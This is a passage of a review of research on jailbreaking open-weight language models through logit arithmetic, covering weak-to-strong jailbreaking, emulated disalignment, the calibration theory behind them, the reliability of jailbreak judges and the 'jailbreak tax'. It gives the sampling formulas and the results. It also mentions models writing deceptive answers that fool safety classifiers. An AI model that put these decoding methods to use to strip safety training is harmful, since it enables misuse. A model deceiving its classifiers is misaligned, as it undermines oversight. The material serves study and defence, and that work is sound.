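### Results on Llama 2

Zhao and colleagues made the small unsafe model by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples that did not overlap with the test requests. They used the original 7B chat model as the small safe model. In the main tests, they set the exponent somewhat above 1. The table shows results on AdvBench, where an attack counted as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases.

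| Model | Success rate | Harm score | GPT-4 rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat alone | 0.2% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Small unsafe 7B model alone | 96.5% | 3.36 | 3.47 |
| 70B steered by the unsafe 7B model | 99.2% | 3.90 | 4.07 |
| 70B steered by the untuned 7B base model | 35.7% | 3.11 | 3.36 |

Steering raised the large model's success rate from 0.2% to 99.2%. But the attacker must already have the small unsafe model, which answered 96.5% of the requests by itself, so steering the large model adds 2.7 percentage points.

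Its main advantage for an attacker is that the answers are more harmful. The harm score rose from 3.36 to 3.90 on AdvBench and from 3.14 to 4.30 on MaliciousInstruct, and GPT-4's ratings rose too. The pattern held on two broader sets of requests. On a sample from SALAD-Bench, for example, the success rate rose only from 94.6% to 97.2%, while the harm score rose from 2.29 to 3.32.

How much these gains mean depends on how reliable the scores are. Zhao and colleagues had two crowdworkers rate each of 100 responses from a steered 13B model and kept the higher rating. These human ratings correlated at 0.43 with the harm score and 0.47 with GPT-4's rating. The correlations are moderate at best, although Zhao and colleagues call them strong, so a rise of half a point is only rough evidence that an answer would help an attacker more. The raters also agreed with the keyword rule about every success,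 but this is little evidence of how the rule handles refusals, because it had counted about 99% of the steered model's responses to this set of requests as successes.

Fine-tuning the small model made a large difference. With the untuned 7B base model instead, the success rate was only 35.7% on the 70B model, which the paper still describes as high, and 39.8% on the 13B model. A base model has learned neither to refuse requests nor to answer them. If the small unsafe model in the worked example gave refusing and answering equal probabilities, the steered model would answer only 32% of the time at a = 1.

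The 35.7% may be too low, however, because it conflicts with GPT-4's average rating of 3.36. If GPT-4 had given the minimum rating of 1 to every response that the keyword rule counted as a refusal, and a 5 to every other response, the average would be only 2.4. GPT-4 must have rated many responses that contained a refusal phrase above 1, unless the average covers only some of the outputs. A steered model might, for instance, apologise in an answer that otherwise complies.

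Zhao and colleagues also steered the 70B model with an even smaller unsafe model, which they made by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter pruned version of Llama-2-7B. The attack succeeded on 74.0% of AdvBench requests. Two 1.3B models together have only 3.7% as many parameters as the target. Without the 1.3B model's own success rate, though, the result doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by adding the large model.

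### System prompts and other models

A system prompt did not stop the attack, although Huang and colleagues had reported that one completely stopped attacks on sampling settings. With a system prompt and a = 1, the attack succeeded on 98.5% of AdvBench requests to the 70B model, even though the small unsafe model had been fine-tuned without the prompt. The attack probably works because the small safe model receives the same prompt. A safety instruction that makes the large model more likely to refuse has the same effect on the small safe model, which increases the ratio that favours an answer and cancels some of the instruction's effect.

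Zhao and colleagues report success rates above 99% on five models from three organisations, but three of the five had little protection before the attack. By the same keyword rule, without the attack, Baichuan2-13B complied with 67.7% of AdvBench requests, Vicuna-13B with 85.0% and InternLM-20B with 92.1%. Only the two Llama 2 models had refused almost all the requests.

In a later test, the team used a jailbroken Llama-3-8B-Instruct to steer Llama-3-70B-Instruct and succeeded on more than 95% of MaliciousInstruct requests. The result suggests that the attack was not limited to Llama 2, but the test covers only one more model family and relies on the same keyword rule.

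### Whether the large model copies the small one

If the small unsafe model answers nearly everything, the steered model might just be repeating those answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing the two models' responses to the same requests. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and word sequences two texts share, and a sentence-similarity score, which estimates how close their meanings are. All three scores are 1 for identical texts.

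For the steered 70B model on AdvBench, BLEU was 0.16 and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, was 0.21. Zhao and colleagues note that translators usually regard a BLEU score above 0.3 as good, and conclude that the large model isn't just copying. The scores do rule out word-for-word repetition, but the model could still be giving the same content in different words. Sentence similarity was much higher, at 0.79 on AdvBench and 0.86 on MaliciousInstruct, which could mean that the answers had the same content or only the same topic.

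Comparing two separate answers from the small unsafe model with each other would have helped. If they overlapped no more than the small and large models' answers did, the low BLEU score would show only that sampled answers vary. Even a clear difference in wording wouldn't show that the large model's answers were more accurate.

There are two better reasons to think that the large model contributes. The ratios cancel where the small models agree, although only partially in practice. Mitchell and colleagues also found that emulated fine-tuning, which uses the same arithmetic, improved factual accuracy, but they tested it on ordinary questions. Lu, Guo and Kong later ran a more direct test using mathematics questions with known answers.

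### Alignment as a forecasting error

Zhao and colleagues justified the rule by intuition and results. Lu, Guo and Kong (2026) ask in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* which way of combining the three models is best, and derive the rule as one answer.

Lu and colleagues treat each model as a forecaster that predicts which token the model would have produced next before safety training. A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, when it gives "408" a probability of 40%, "408" comes next 40% of the time. A model trained to refuse mathematics is then a knowledgeable forecaster with a consistent bias, because it keeps predicting "Sorry" where the earlier model would have given an answer. Lu and colleagues present this as a modelling choice that makes analysis possible and don't claim that it describes what safety training does inside a model.

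The small models help estimate the bias that safety training introduced into the large model. The small unsafe model, called the helper in the paper, has less knowledge than the large model but lacks this bias. The small safe model, called the predictor, approximates the large model's output. The difference between helper and predictor therefore estimates the bias, and subtracting it from the large model's prediction should bring that prediction closer to what it would have been before alignment.

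To compare ways of doing this, the theory needs a penalty for bad forecasts. It uses proper losses, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in training language models, is one of them:

loss = −log p(y)

where y is the token that actually comes next. Lu and colleagues look for the rule with the largest guaranteed reduction in average loss, compared with using the large model alone. The guarantee must hold in every situation that fits their assumptions.

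Each proper loss comes with its own way of transforming probabilities. The best rule transforms all three forecasts, adds the helper's and subtracts the predictor's from the large model's, and converts the result back into probabilities. For cross-entropy the transformation is the logarithm. Adding and subtracting logarithms amounts to multiplying and dividing probabilities, so the best rule is

P_new(v) = (1 / Z) × P_strong(v) × P_unsafe(v) / P_safe(v)

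This rule is weak-to-strong jailbreaking with a = 1. Other losses lead to other rules. For quadratic loss, which penalises squared errors, the best rule adds differences between probabilities instead of multiplying by ratios.

Under cross-entropy, the guaranteed improvement equals the KL divergence of the helper's forecast from the predictor's. In the two-token example, that is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76

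An improvement of 1.76 means that the probability given to the correct token rises by a factor of about 5.8, on a geometric average. No rule can guarantee more, because the large model's forecast might add no useful information to the helper's, in which case the best any rule could do is repeat the helper's forecast. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over the large model, but not over the small unsafe model alone.

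It also covers less than the attack Zhao and colleagues ran, since it supports an exponent of exactly 1 and their main results used a larger one. It concerns single tokens, so, like emulated fine-tuning, it doesn't account for how early choices affect the rest of an answer. A lower forecasting loss also doesn't necessarily mean a higher attack success rate, because a few decisive tokens matter more to an attacker than the average one.

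### The assumptions and how far the theory relaxes them

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The helper is calibrated to the pre-alignment text. Whenever it gives a set of probabilities for the next token, those are the true frequencies.
- The predictor is right on average about the large model. Across all the cases in which the helper gives a particular forecast, the predictor's forecast equals the average of the large model's.

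Real models are unlikely to meet either condition exactly. A 7B model fine-tuned on 100 harmful answers has learned to comply, which is different from giving accurate probabilities for what an earlier model would have said. An untuned base model seems closer to a pre-alignment forecaster, yet it was a much worse helper in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The theory makes more sense if "pre-alignment" means a model that already follows instructions but hasn't learned to refuse. Such a model may never have existed, because developers often teach the two together.

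Lu and colleagues also prove a version that allows both small models to be wrong. It can be written as

improvement ≥ D(true reference, large model's average forecast) − D(true reference, corrected average forecast)

where D is the measure of distance that goes with the chosen loss (KL divergence in the case of cross-entropy). The first term is the bias that needs correcting, and the second is the error that remains after an imperfect correction. If the small models are nearly right, the remaining error is small and the guarantee survives almost intact. If they are badly wrong, it can exceed the original bias, and the theorem then promises nothing. This could happen when the helper answers a question that the reference model would itself have refused.

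The size of the error for real models is unknown, because nobody can observe the pre-alignment distribution directly. Lu and colleagues argue from the attack's success that ordinary small models are calibrated well enough. This is plausible, but the attack could succeed for other reasons, so its success isn't an independent check of the assumptions. For example, a helper that pushes hard towards compliance might do well in an attack because it overestimates how often the reference model would comply.

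### Tests on Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-120b

Lu and colleagues note that multiplying by ratios is unstable when probabilities are tiny, while adding differences is more stable but often corrects too little. They use the theory to develop a hybrid rule that combines both corrections to limit the effect of noisy small probabilities. They prove that the rule is optimal under cross-entropy when there are only two possible tokens. For a full vocabulary, the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

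They tested the rules on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and gpt-oss-120b, using all 200 requests in one version of HarmBench and 200 from StrongREJECT. The helpers were small models from the same families, which other developers had modified so that they no longer refused. The predictors were official small versions. A classifier trained for HarmBench measured success, and a separate judge model scored the answers on the StrongREJECT criteria. Both evaluate an answer's content, unlike the keyword rule.

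On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the hybrid rule was broadly competitive with the alternatives. On gpt-oss-120b, it did much better than they did, matching the success rate of the helper alone, while weak-to-strong jailbreaking and the purely multiplicative and additive rules all stayed below 30%. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking's near-perfect results on Llama 2 therefore did not carry over to a model with more thorough safety training.

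Lu and colleagues attribute the older rule's weakness to noise in low probabilities. A firmer refusal by the large model could also explain part of it. If the large model in the worked example gave the answer a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the same two small models would raise it to only 0.008 at a = 1. The additive rule is less sensitive to noise and can raise a token's probability from near zero, yet its rate is low, which suggests that neither explanation is complete.

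An attacker who has the helper could ask it directly and get an answer about as often as from the steered large model, as was true of the 7B model in the earlier experiments. The attack is therefore worth the extra computation only if the large model's answers are better. Harm scores can't show whether they are, because they don't measure whether an answer is correct, but Lu and colleagues' mathematics tests do.

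## Experiments that subtract the aligned model from its base model

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking requires a small model that already answers harmful requests, which the attacker must find or fine-tune. Emulated disalignment needs only a base model and its aligned version, which developers often release together, and steers the base model away from the aligned one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Emulated Disalignment* and claimed that the more effort a developer puts into making a model safe, the more harm an attacker can do by reversing that effort.

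### From a reward to a sampling rule

The derivation starts from the formulas for a tuned model and its implied reward that Mitchell and colleagues used in emulated fine-tuning. With the strength of the KL penalty folded into the reward r, they become

aligned(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) ) / Z(x)

and, rearranged,

r(x, y) = log [ aligned(y | x) / base(y | x) ] + log Z(x)

The scaling factor Z(x) is the same for every answer to a given request, so the log ratio of the two models' probabilities ranks the answers as the reward does. If alignment made refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, the ratio is high for refusals and low for harmful answers. Anyone who has both models can therefore compute a safety reward.

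The next step is to turn the reward around. Someone who wanted to train a harmful model could minimise it while keeping the penalty:

maximise E[ −a × r(x, y) ] − KL(π ‖ base)

Here a is a positive number that sets how strongly training pushes against safety. This is the ordinary alignment objective with −a × r in place of r, so its solution has the same form as the aligned model above. Leaving out factors that don't depend on the answer,

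disaligned(y | x) ∝ base(y | x) × exp( −a × r(x, y) )

∝ base(y | x) × [ aligned(y | x) / base(y | x) ]^(−a)

= base(y | x)^(a+1) / aligned(y | x)^a

The last line contains only probabilities that the two released models provide, so the attacker doesn't have to train anything. At a = 0, it gives the base model.

Zhou and colleagues checked that the log ratio behaves like a safety reward, using pairs of responses to harmful queries in which people had preferred one response to the other. In all four model families they tested, the responses with the lowest ratios tended to be the rejected ones. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), which is about preserving safety during fine-tuning, compares the same two sets of probabilities to find the tokens that an aligned model relies on for safe answers.

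But the ratio reflects everything that changed between the two models, including style, formatting and the ability to follow instructions. Minimising it pushes the output away from those qualities as well as from safety.

### From whole answers to single tokens

Because sampling whole answers from this formula isn't feasible, Zhou and colleagues use the shortcut from emulated fine-tuning and apply the rule to one token at a time:

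P_new(v) = (1 / Z) × P_base(v)^(a+1) / P_aligned(v)^a

Both probabilities depend on the request and the answer so far, and Z now makes the next-token probabilities add up to 1.

The token-by-token rule is only an approximation because the rule for whole answers accounts for what could follow each token. Suppose "The" and "We" both begin answers, and the base and aligned models each give them a probability of 0.5. After "The", the two models assign the same probabilities to every continuation. After "We", the base model goes on to answer 90% of the time, but the aligned model switches to a refusal 90% of the time. With a = 0.5, the whole-answer rule would choose "We" 73% of the time, because safety training has suppressed the answers that follow it. The token-by-token rule would choose each word 50% of the time, because both models give the two words equal probability.

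If the aligned and base models disagree only over the first few tokens, as the shallow-alignment account holds, the approximation should be good because there are few later differences to account for. Its error grows when training has also changed the model's predictions for later tokens.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tested the same approximation for a benign purpose. Their rule combines the logits of an aligned model and its starting model:

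z_new = λ × z_aligned + (1 − λ) × z_start

Setting λ to −a and using the base model as the starting model gives emulated disalignment. Liu, Guo and colleagues used only zero or positive values of λ, which let a developer preview how a model would behave after weaker or stronger alignment training. On a summarisation task, the preview closely matched models the team had retrained, even when λ was well above 1. At very high values, the text in some of their other examples became incoherent. These results support the token-by-token shortcut for positive values of λ, but they don't test it for negative values.

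### Why stronger alignment could backfire

Suppose the base version of the model that refuses mathematics begins with a refusal 30% of the time and an answer 70% of the time. The table applies the rule with two aligned versions, one safer than the other.

| | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Aligned model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Base model steered away from it, a = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
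| Safer aligned model | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Base model steered away from it, a = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

For the first aligned model, the rule gives answering a weight of 0.70^1.5 / 0.05^0.5 = 2.62 and refusing a weight of 0.30^1.5 / 0.95^0.5 = 0.17. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. The safer model is five times less likely to answer than the first, and because that probability is in the denominator, steering away from the safer model makes an answer even more likely.

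This arithmetic underlies the claim that alignment can backfire, but the effect in the example is small. The base model answers 70% of the time without any steering. Subtracting the first aligned model adds 24 percentage points, and the extra safety training adds only 3 more. In this two-token case, the attacker could get the same benefit without the extra training by increasing a. Raising it from 0.5 to about 0.72 with the first aligned model also gives 97%.

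### Results on four families of models

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of 7B models. The Llama 2 and Mistral pairs each combined a base model with the same developer's chat model. The Llama 1 pair used Vicuna as the aligned model. The Alpaca pair used Beaver-7B as the aligned model and Alpaca-7B as the "base", though Alpaca-7B already follows instructions and only the safety training is missing.

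The team drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless queries from each of three datasets, which were Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, ToxicChat and the evaluation set for OpenAI's moderation tool. They sampled responses with five random seeds, then classified them with OpenAI's moderation tool, which took only the response as input, and Llama Guard, which also took the query.

The team compared the attack with three methods that also need no training. The first two gave the base model or the aligned model a malicious system prompt, an instruction to behave harmfully. The third subtracted the base model from itself, using a malicious prompt on one side and a benign prompt on the other. These are the average shares of responses that the detectors classified as harmful:

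| Family | Aligned model, malicious prompt | Base model, malicious prompt | Base model minus itself | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

Emulated disalignment had the highest harmful rate in 43 of the 48 combinations of model family, query set, query type and detector. All five exceptions were harmful queries judged by OpenAI's detector. The team chose one value of a for each family by trial and error on fewer than 50 queries of their own, so better values might have raised the rates.

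The base model with a malicious prompt is the most important comparison, because the attack starts from that model and prompt. On Llama 2, the subtraction raised the harmful rate from 21.3% to 37.0%. Comparing 37.0% with the aligned model's 2.1% would overstate the attack's effect, since most of that difference comes from using the base model.

Part of the remaining gain doesn't depend on safety training either. Subtracting the base model from itself raised Llama 2's rate by 6.7 points, and using the aligned model added another 9.0. For Alpaca, the gains were 20.1 and 10.1 points. Across the four families, using the aligned model added about 6 to 10 points.

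### Harmful answers to harmless questions

The averages above combine harmful and harmless queries. Separating them, and averaging over the three query sets and two detectors, gives a less dramatic picture:

| Family | Harmful queries, base model | Harmful queries, steered | Harmless queries, base model | Harmless queries, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 31.7% | 42.6% | 7.4% | 21.5% |
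| Llama 2 | 32.1% | 45.8% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| Mistral | 27.1% | 38.1% | 3.5% | 15.8% |
| Alpaca | 42.0% | 62.2% | 12.8% | 53.0% |

The paper's abstract states that the attack doubles the harmfulness of the base models, but on harmful queries the harmfulness rate rose by only a third to a half. More than half of the increase in each model family's overall average came from harmless queries.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a base model with a malicious prompt sometimes writes a few harmful words even in reply to an innocent question. Those words become part of both models' context, so the rule amplifies harm in the rest of the reply as it would in a harmful exchange.

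The sample responses cast further doubt on how useful the attack is. One question in the harmful set asked what the model knew about abandoned buildings. All three comparison methods gave plain, informative replies, while the steered model drifted into offensive remarks about other subjects. The detectors flagged only the steered response. A harmful rate based on such detectors measures how often a model writes objectionable text, including text that wouldn't help anyone carry out a harmful request.

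An attacker who has the base model could get most of what the attack achieved in the main test more simply, by adding examples to the base model's prompt. For the three families other than Alpaca, five examples of harmful exchanges made the base model about as harmful as the steered model without examples. Examples also made the steered model more harmful, so the subtraction still had some effect.

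### When the subtraction goes too far

Zhou and colleagues found that the harmful rate first rose and then fell as a increased, both in all four model families and in Llama 2 models from 7B to 70B. In their samples, the text became repetitive at a moderately high value of a, then broke down into strings of symbols and malformed links. They compare this to over-optimisation in ordinary training, when a model gets a high score from an imperfect reward by producing poor answers.

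One likely cause is that ratios between very small probabilities are unstable, which also affects weak-to-strong jailbreaking. Suppose the base model gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.001 and the first aligned model in the mathematics example gives it 0.0000001. The steered model would choose this token about 3% of the time at a = 0.5 and about half the time at a = 1. The aligned model suppresses nonsense even more strongly than it suppresses answers, so a large enough value of a favours nonsense.

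The Alpaca pair tolerated a larger value of a than the other three. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Alpaca-7B's training on instructions. The difference between Alpaca and Beaver may also be a cleaner measure of safety, since both models already follow instructions.

The two models can come from different families. Llama 1, Llama 2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, so the team could subtract any of their aligned models from any of their base models, keeping *a* fixed. Subtracting Llama 2's chat model from its base model gave a harmful rate of 42.2%, and subtracting Vicuna from the same base model gave 41.3%. Subtracting Beaver gave 31.8%, still above the 21.3% of the base model alone.

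### Comparison with a model trained to be harmful

To test the backfire claim directly, Zhou and colleagues trained a series of models that differed only in how strongly the training pushed for safety. They made the base model by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses in Anthropic's data. They then made seven aligned models using direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The reward's weight relative to the KL penalty was 64 times as large in the strongest training as in the weakest.

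The team also made seven harmful models by training towards the rejected responses at the same seven strengths. They then applied emulated disalignment to each aligned model. A separate model, trained on the same human preferences, scored the safety of every model's answers to harmful queries.

The claim that a safer aligned model gives less safe output after subtraction held over most of the range. Emulated disalignment at a = 1 even produced less safe answers than a model trained to be harmful at the same strength.

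That second result is surprising because, in theory, the rule for whole answers at a = 1 gives exactly the model that ideal training towards the rejected responses would produce. The advantage must come from something the theory leaves out, such as training that stopped short of its ideal result. The experiment also tested only this type of training, not fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, which quickly undid Llama 2's safety training in tests by Qi and colleagues.

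At the strongest levels of safety training, emulated disalignment instead did much worse than direct training, and values of a above 1 widened the gap. At the highest level, the method's answers tended to be short, which limited how harmful they could be. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the token-by-token approximation fails here because a very harmful answer requires planning across the whole sequence.

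Overshooting is another possible explanation. Stronger training makes the two models differ more, so the same a moves the output further. The team found that the safest models generally needed a smaller a. The backfire claim therefore holds only up to a point, even in the experiment designed to test it.

A later study of rare coding errors also suggests that, at least on one coding task, stronger training mainly changes how far a given value of a moves the model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, applied the same subtraction to Qwen3-8B and versions of it fine-tuned to write either a secure or an insecure line of code. The longer they trained a version, the smaller the value of a that made insecure code almost certain. But at the same KL divergence from the original model, all six versions failed at nearly the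 same rate. This is weak evidence about refusals, because the comparison used a single coding prompt.

### Later uses of the same arithmetic

Reichherzer and colleagues wanted to measure failures that are too rare to count. In their main example, 2,000 ordinary samples from either the original Qwen3-8B or the version trained to be secure typically contained no insecure code. After subtraction, 124 of 1,024 samples were insecure. From such batches they estimated how often the unsteered models fail, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting.

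The study shows that the subtraction works on a newer model, using an objective test of success, but it doesn't replicate the attack on harmful requests. It also shows that the method can add most when the target behavior is rare without steering. The original Qwen3-8B hardly ever made the mistake, whereas base models often answer harmful requests without any steering.

Other researchers use related arithmetic to find or prevent unwanted behaviour. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant to estimate how often it behaves harmfully. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on "logit diff amplification", which *Diff Mining* (2026) cites. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) instead steers a protein-design model away from a copy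 fine-tuned on toxic proteins. The defence that Bach and colleagues tested against prefills similarly penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one did.

### What follows for open release

Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers should reconsider whether to release even safety-aligned models openly. They argue that releasing a strong base model alongside its aligned version could unintentionally enable malicious use.

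Their experiments don't support such a broad conclusion. The attack requires the base model, which has no safety training to defeat. The paper calls base models strong baselines for producing harmful responses and describes the attack as a way to make them more harmful. Reichherzer and colleagues similarly note that anyone able to run their own method already has the less safe of the two models. If the results are an argument against releasing any model, they are mainly an argument against releasing the base model, and most of that argument would hold without the subtraction attack.

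A developer could respond by publishing only the aligned model. Recent practice varies. Alibaba released base models for at least part of its Qwen3 family, including the 14B base model used in the FAR.AI study. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduces two open-weight reasoning models but no base model.

Withholding the base model blocks the simplest version of emulated disalignment. An attacker could still subtract the aligned model from another base model with the same vocabulary, as in the cross-family tests. But the subtraction steers the other base model, so the answers would depend mainly on what that model learned in training. If it were much weaker than the withheld one, the attacker would lose the benefit of the newer aligned model.

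A larger problem with withholding the base model is that people can partly undo alignment training. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b*, a researcher named Morris reported that he had reversed the model's alignment and brought it close to its pretrained state. His reconstruction may differ from the base model OpenAI kept, but an attacker who has made one already has a less aligned model and may not need the subtraction. Withholding the base model also doesn't stop prefills, which worked on nearly every request to both gpt-oss models when Struppek and colleagues skipped the reasoning.

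Withholding base models also hinders safety research. Qi and colleagues measured shallow alignment by comparing aligned models with their base versions, and outside researchers couldn't repeat those measurements on a model whose base version is private.

Testing a model after deliberately making it less safe is a more direct way to judge its release. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to assess whether releasing it would significantly advance open models' capabilities in biology. It concluded that it would not, because on most of the evaluations at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version without such training. Comparing the model with existing open models addresses marginal risk, the risk added by the release, which researchers cannot determine from the rates of harmful output for a base model and its steered version.

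## Tests with checkable answers: how good the forced output is

Attack success rates don't measure whether the answers are correct, and researchers rarely check dangerous instructions because checking them takes specialist knowledge and can itself be dangerous. A more reliable test is to make a model refuse harmless questions with known answers, attack it, and grade its answers.

### How judges distort success rates

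Keyword matching can overstate an attack's success, as the low harm scores under altered sampling settings suggested, but it can also understate it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak with a 0% success rate on every model under AdvBench's keyword rule, but up to 43% on GPT models under another judge. In the paper's other example, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), a study of small models, also found that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

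Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. Precision is the share of a judge's reported successes that people also labelled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge reported as successes. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the success rate for the same responses under each judge, compared with 45% under the human labels.

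| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models given a prompt that Gao didn't tune, so larger judge models might do better. Lu and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to judge success on harmful requests.

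To correct for false successes, Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision. But precision depends on the share of responses that are harmful. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in this set. If an attack really succeeded on 5% of requests, the classifier would report about 20%, and the correction would lower that only to 17%.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under several attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. On a balanced subset, four judges did only slightly better than chance. This result exaggerates how badly judges do in general, because people rated only responses that an earlier judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most clear refusals. It is more relevant to attacks that make many attempts and keep whatever the judge accepts. One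 such attack ranked strongest in a comparison, but weakest after the team corrected for the judge's precision.

Even the human raters in that study judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could label instructions harmful when the instructions wouldn't work. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which many apparent jailbreaks produced invented or useless instructions. In another study they cite, models wrote deceptive answers that only sounded harmful, and these fooled safety classifiers.

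### Making a harmless subject forbidden

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) built real versions of the model that refuses mathematics. They used 1,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, harder competition problems from the MATH benchmark, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. To make Llama 3.1 models refuse one of the subjects, they either added a system prompt that banned it or fine-tuned the model on examples of refusals. The 70B model refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems with the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning.

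The team then attacked these models and measured how often they answered and how often their answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that the attack costs:

tax = 1 − (accuracy when the model answers / normal accuracy)

Suppose a model normally solves 90 of 100 problems. After a jailbreak it answers 80 of them and gets 60 right, so its accuracy when it answers is 75%. The tax is 1 − 0.75/0.90, or about 17%. The 20 unanswered problems lower the attack's success rate but aren't counted in the tax.

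Refusals added for an experiment may be easier to undo than a developer's own safety training. The team therefore also reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous subjects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them without any extra training. As a control, they rewrote the same problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, to separate the drop in accuracy caused by the jailbreak from the difficulty of oddly worded questions.

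### What different jailbreaks cost

The eight attacks differed widely in how much they reduced accuracy. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, reduced accuracy on the grade-school problems by up to 91%. The 70B model normally solved 93.9% of them, so a reduction that large leaves it solving about 8%. On the hardest MATH problems, translating the question reduced accuracy by more than 40%. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing had little effect on accuracy, as did filling the prompt with examples of answered questions. When a system prompt had imposed the ban, adding an instruction to answer the banned questions didn't reduce accuracy at all, so the ban itself hadn't damaged the model's ability.

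Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and the jailbreak tax it imposed. PAIR got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of the reworded problems, but some attacks on that model cut accuracy by up to 26%. In one example, a jailbroken model explained its working in detail but arrived at 7 when the correct answer was 20. The StrongREJECT formula, which rewards answers for being specific and convincing, could give such a solution a high score.

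The tax may be shrinking on newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's Claude models on five science benchmarks. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% with maximum reasoning. Nikolić's team had found that the tax did not shrink with size across Llama 3.1 models from 8B to 405B.

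The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the request in a cipher, which weaker models often failed to decode. Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more when a jailbreak added more text to the request. Attacks on the sampler don't change the request, so they should avoid both problems, but neither study tested one.

### Steering a model that refuses mathematics

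Lu and colleagues applied logit steering to the 70B Llama 3.1 model that Nikolić's team had fine-tuned to refuse mathematics. The small model that answers was the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, and the small model that refuses was an 8B version with the same kind of refusal training as the target. They tested the models on 300 problems from GSM8K and 300 from each of three levels of MATH. The table shows the share of all problems each model answered correctly, counting refusals and unfinished answers as wrong.

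| | GSM8K | MATH level 1 | MATH level 3 | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small helper alone | 85% | 61% | 37% | 10% |
| Large model before refusal training | about 89% | 70% | 52% | 22% |
| Weak-to-strong, opening tokens only | 81% | 70% | 51% | 13% |
| Weak-to-strong, every token | 86% | 73% | 56% | 26% |
| Hybrid rule | 88% | 79% | 55% | 19% |

(The 89% follows from the reported taxes. Both weak-to-strong rows use an exponent of 1.)

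The experiments on harmful requests left open whether a steered model gives better answers than the small helper alone. At level 3 it clearly does, since the hybrid rule got 55% of problems right and the helper got 37%, a gap far too large to be chance with 300 problems. The 3-point gap between the hybrid rule and the original large model could easily be chance, so steering recovered roughly the large model's full ability. The grade-school problems can't test this because the helper is nearly as good at them as the large model. On those problems, the tax was zero for the hybrid rule and at most 7% for every version of weak-to-strong.

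At level 3, the model gave a final answer to 96% of problems when steered at every token and to 80% when steered only at the start. Some of the missing answers may be late refusals, which would mean this model's refusal training affected more than the first few tokens. Others hit the limit on answer length.

This test probably overstates how well the attack works. The helper is an undamaged model that is good at mathematics, and the small refusing model was trained to refuse in much the same way as the target, so the difference between them closely matches the change the attacker wants to undo. Someone attacking a developer's own safety training has only a rougher match, which may partly explain why the older steering rules did so much worse on gpt-oss-120b.

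### Why some taxes are negative

The hybrid rule's tax at level 3 was −15%, as though the jailbreak had made the model better at mathematics. The model answered 92% of the problems and got 55% of all the problems right, so its accuracy on the ones it answered was about 60%. The original model's accuracy was 52%, so the tax is 1 − 0.60/0.52, or about −0.15.

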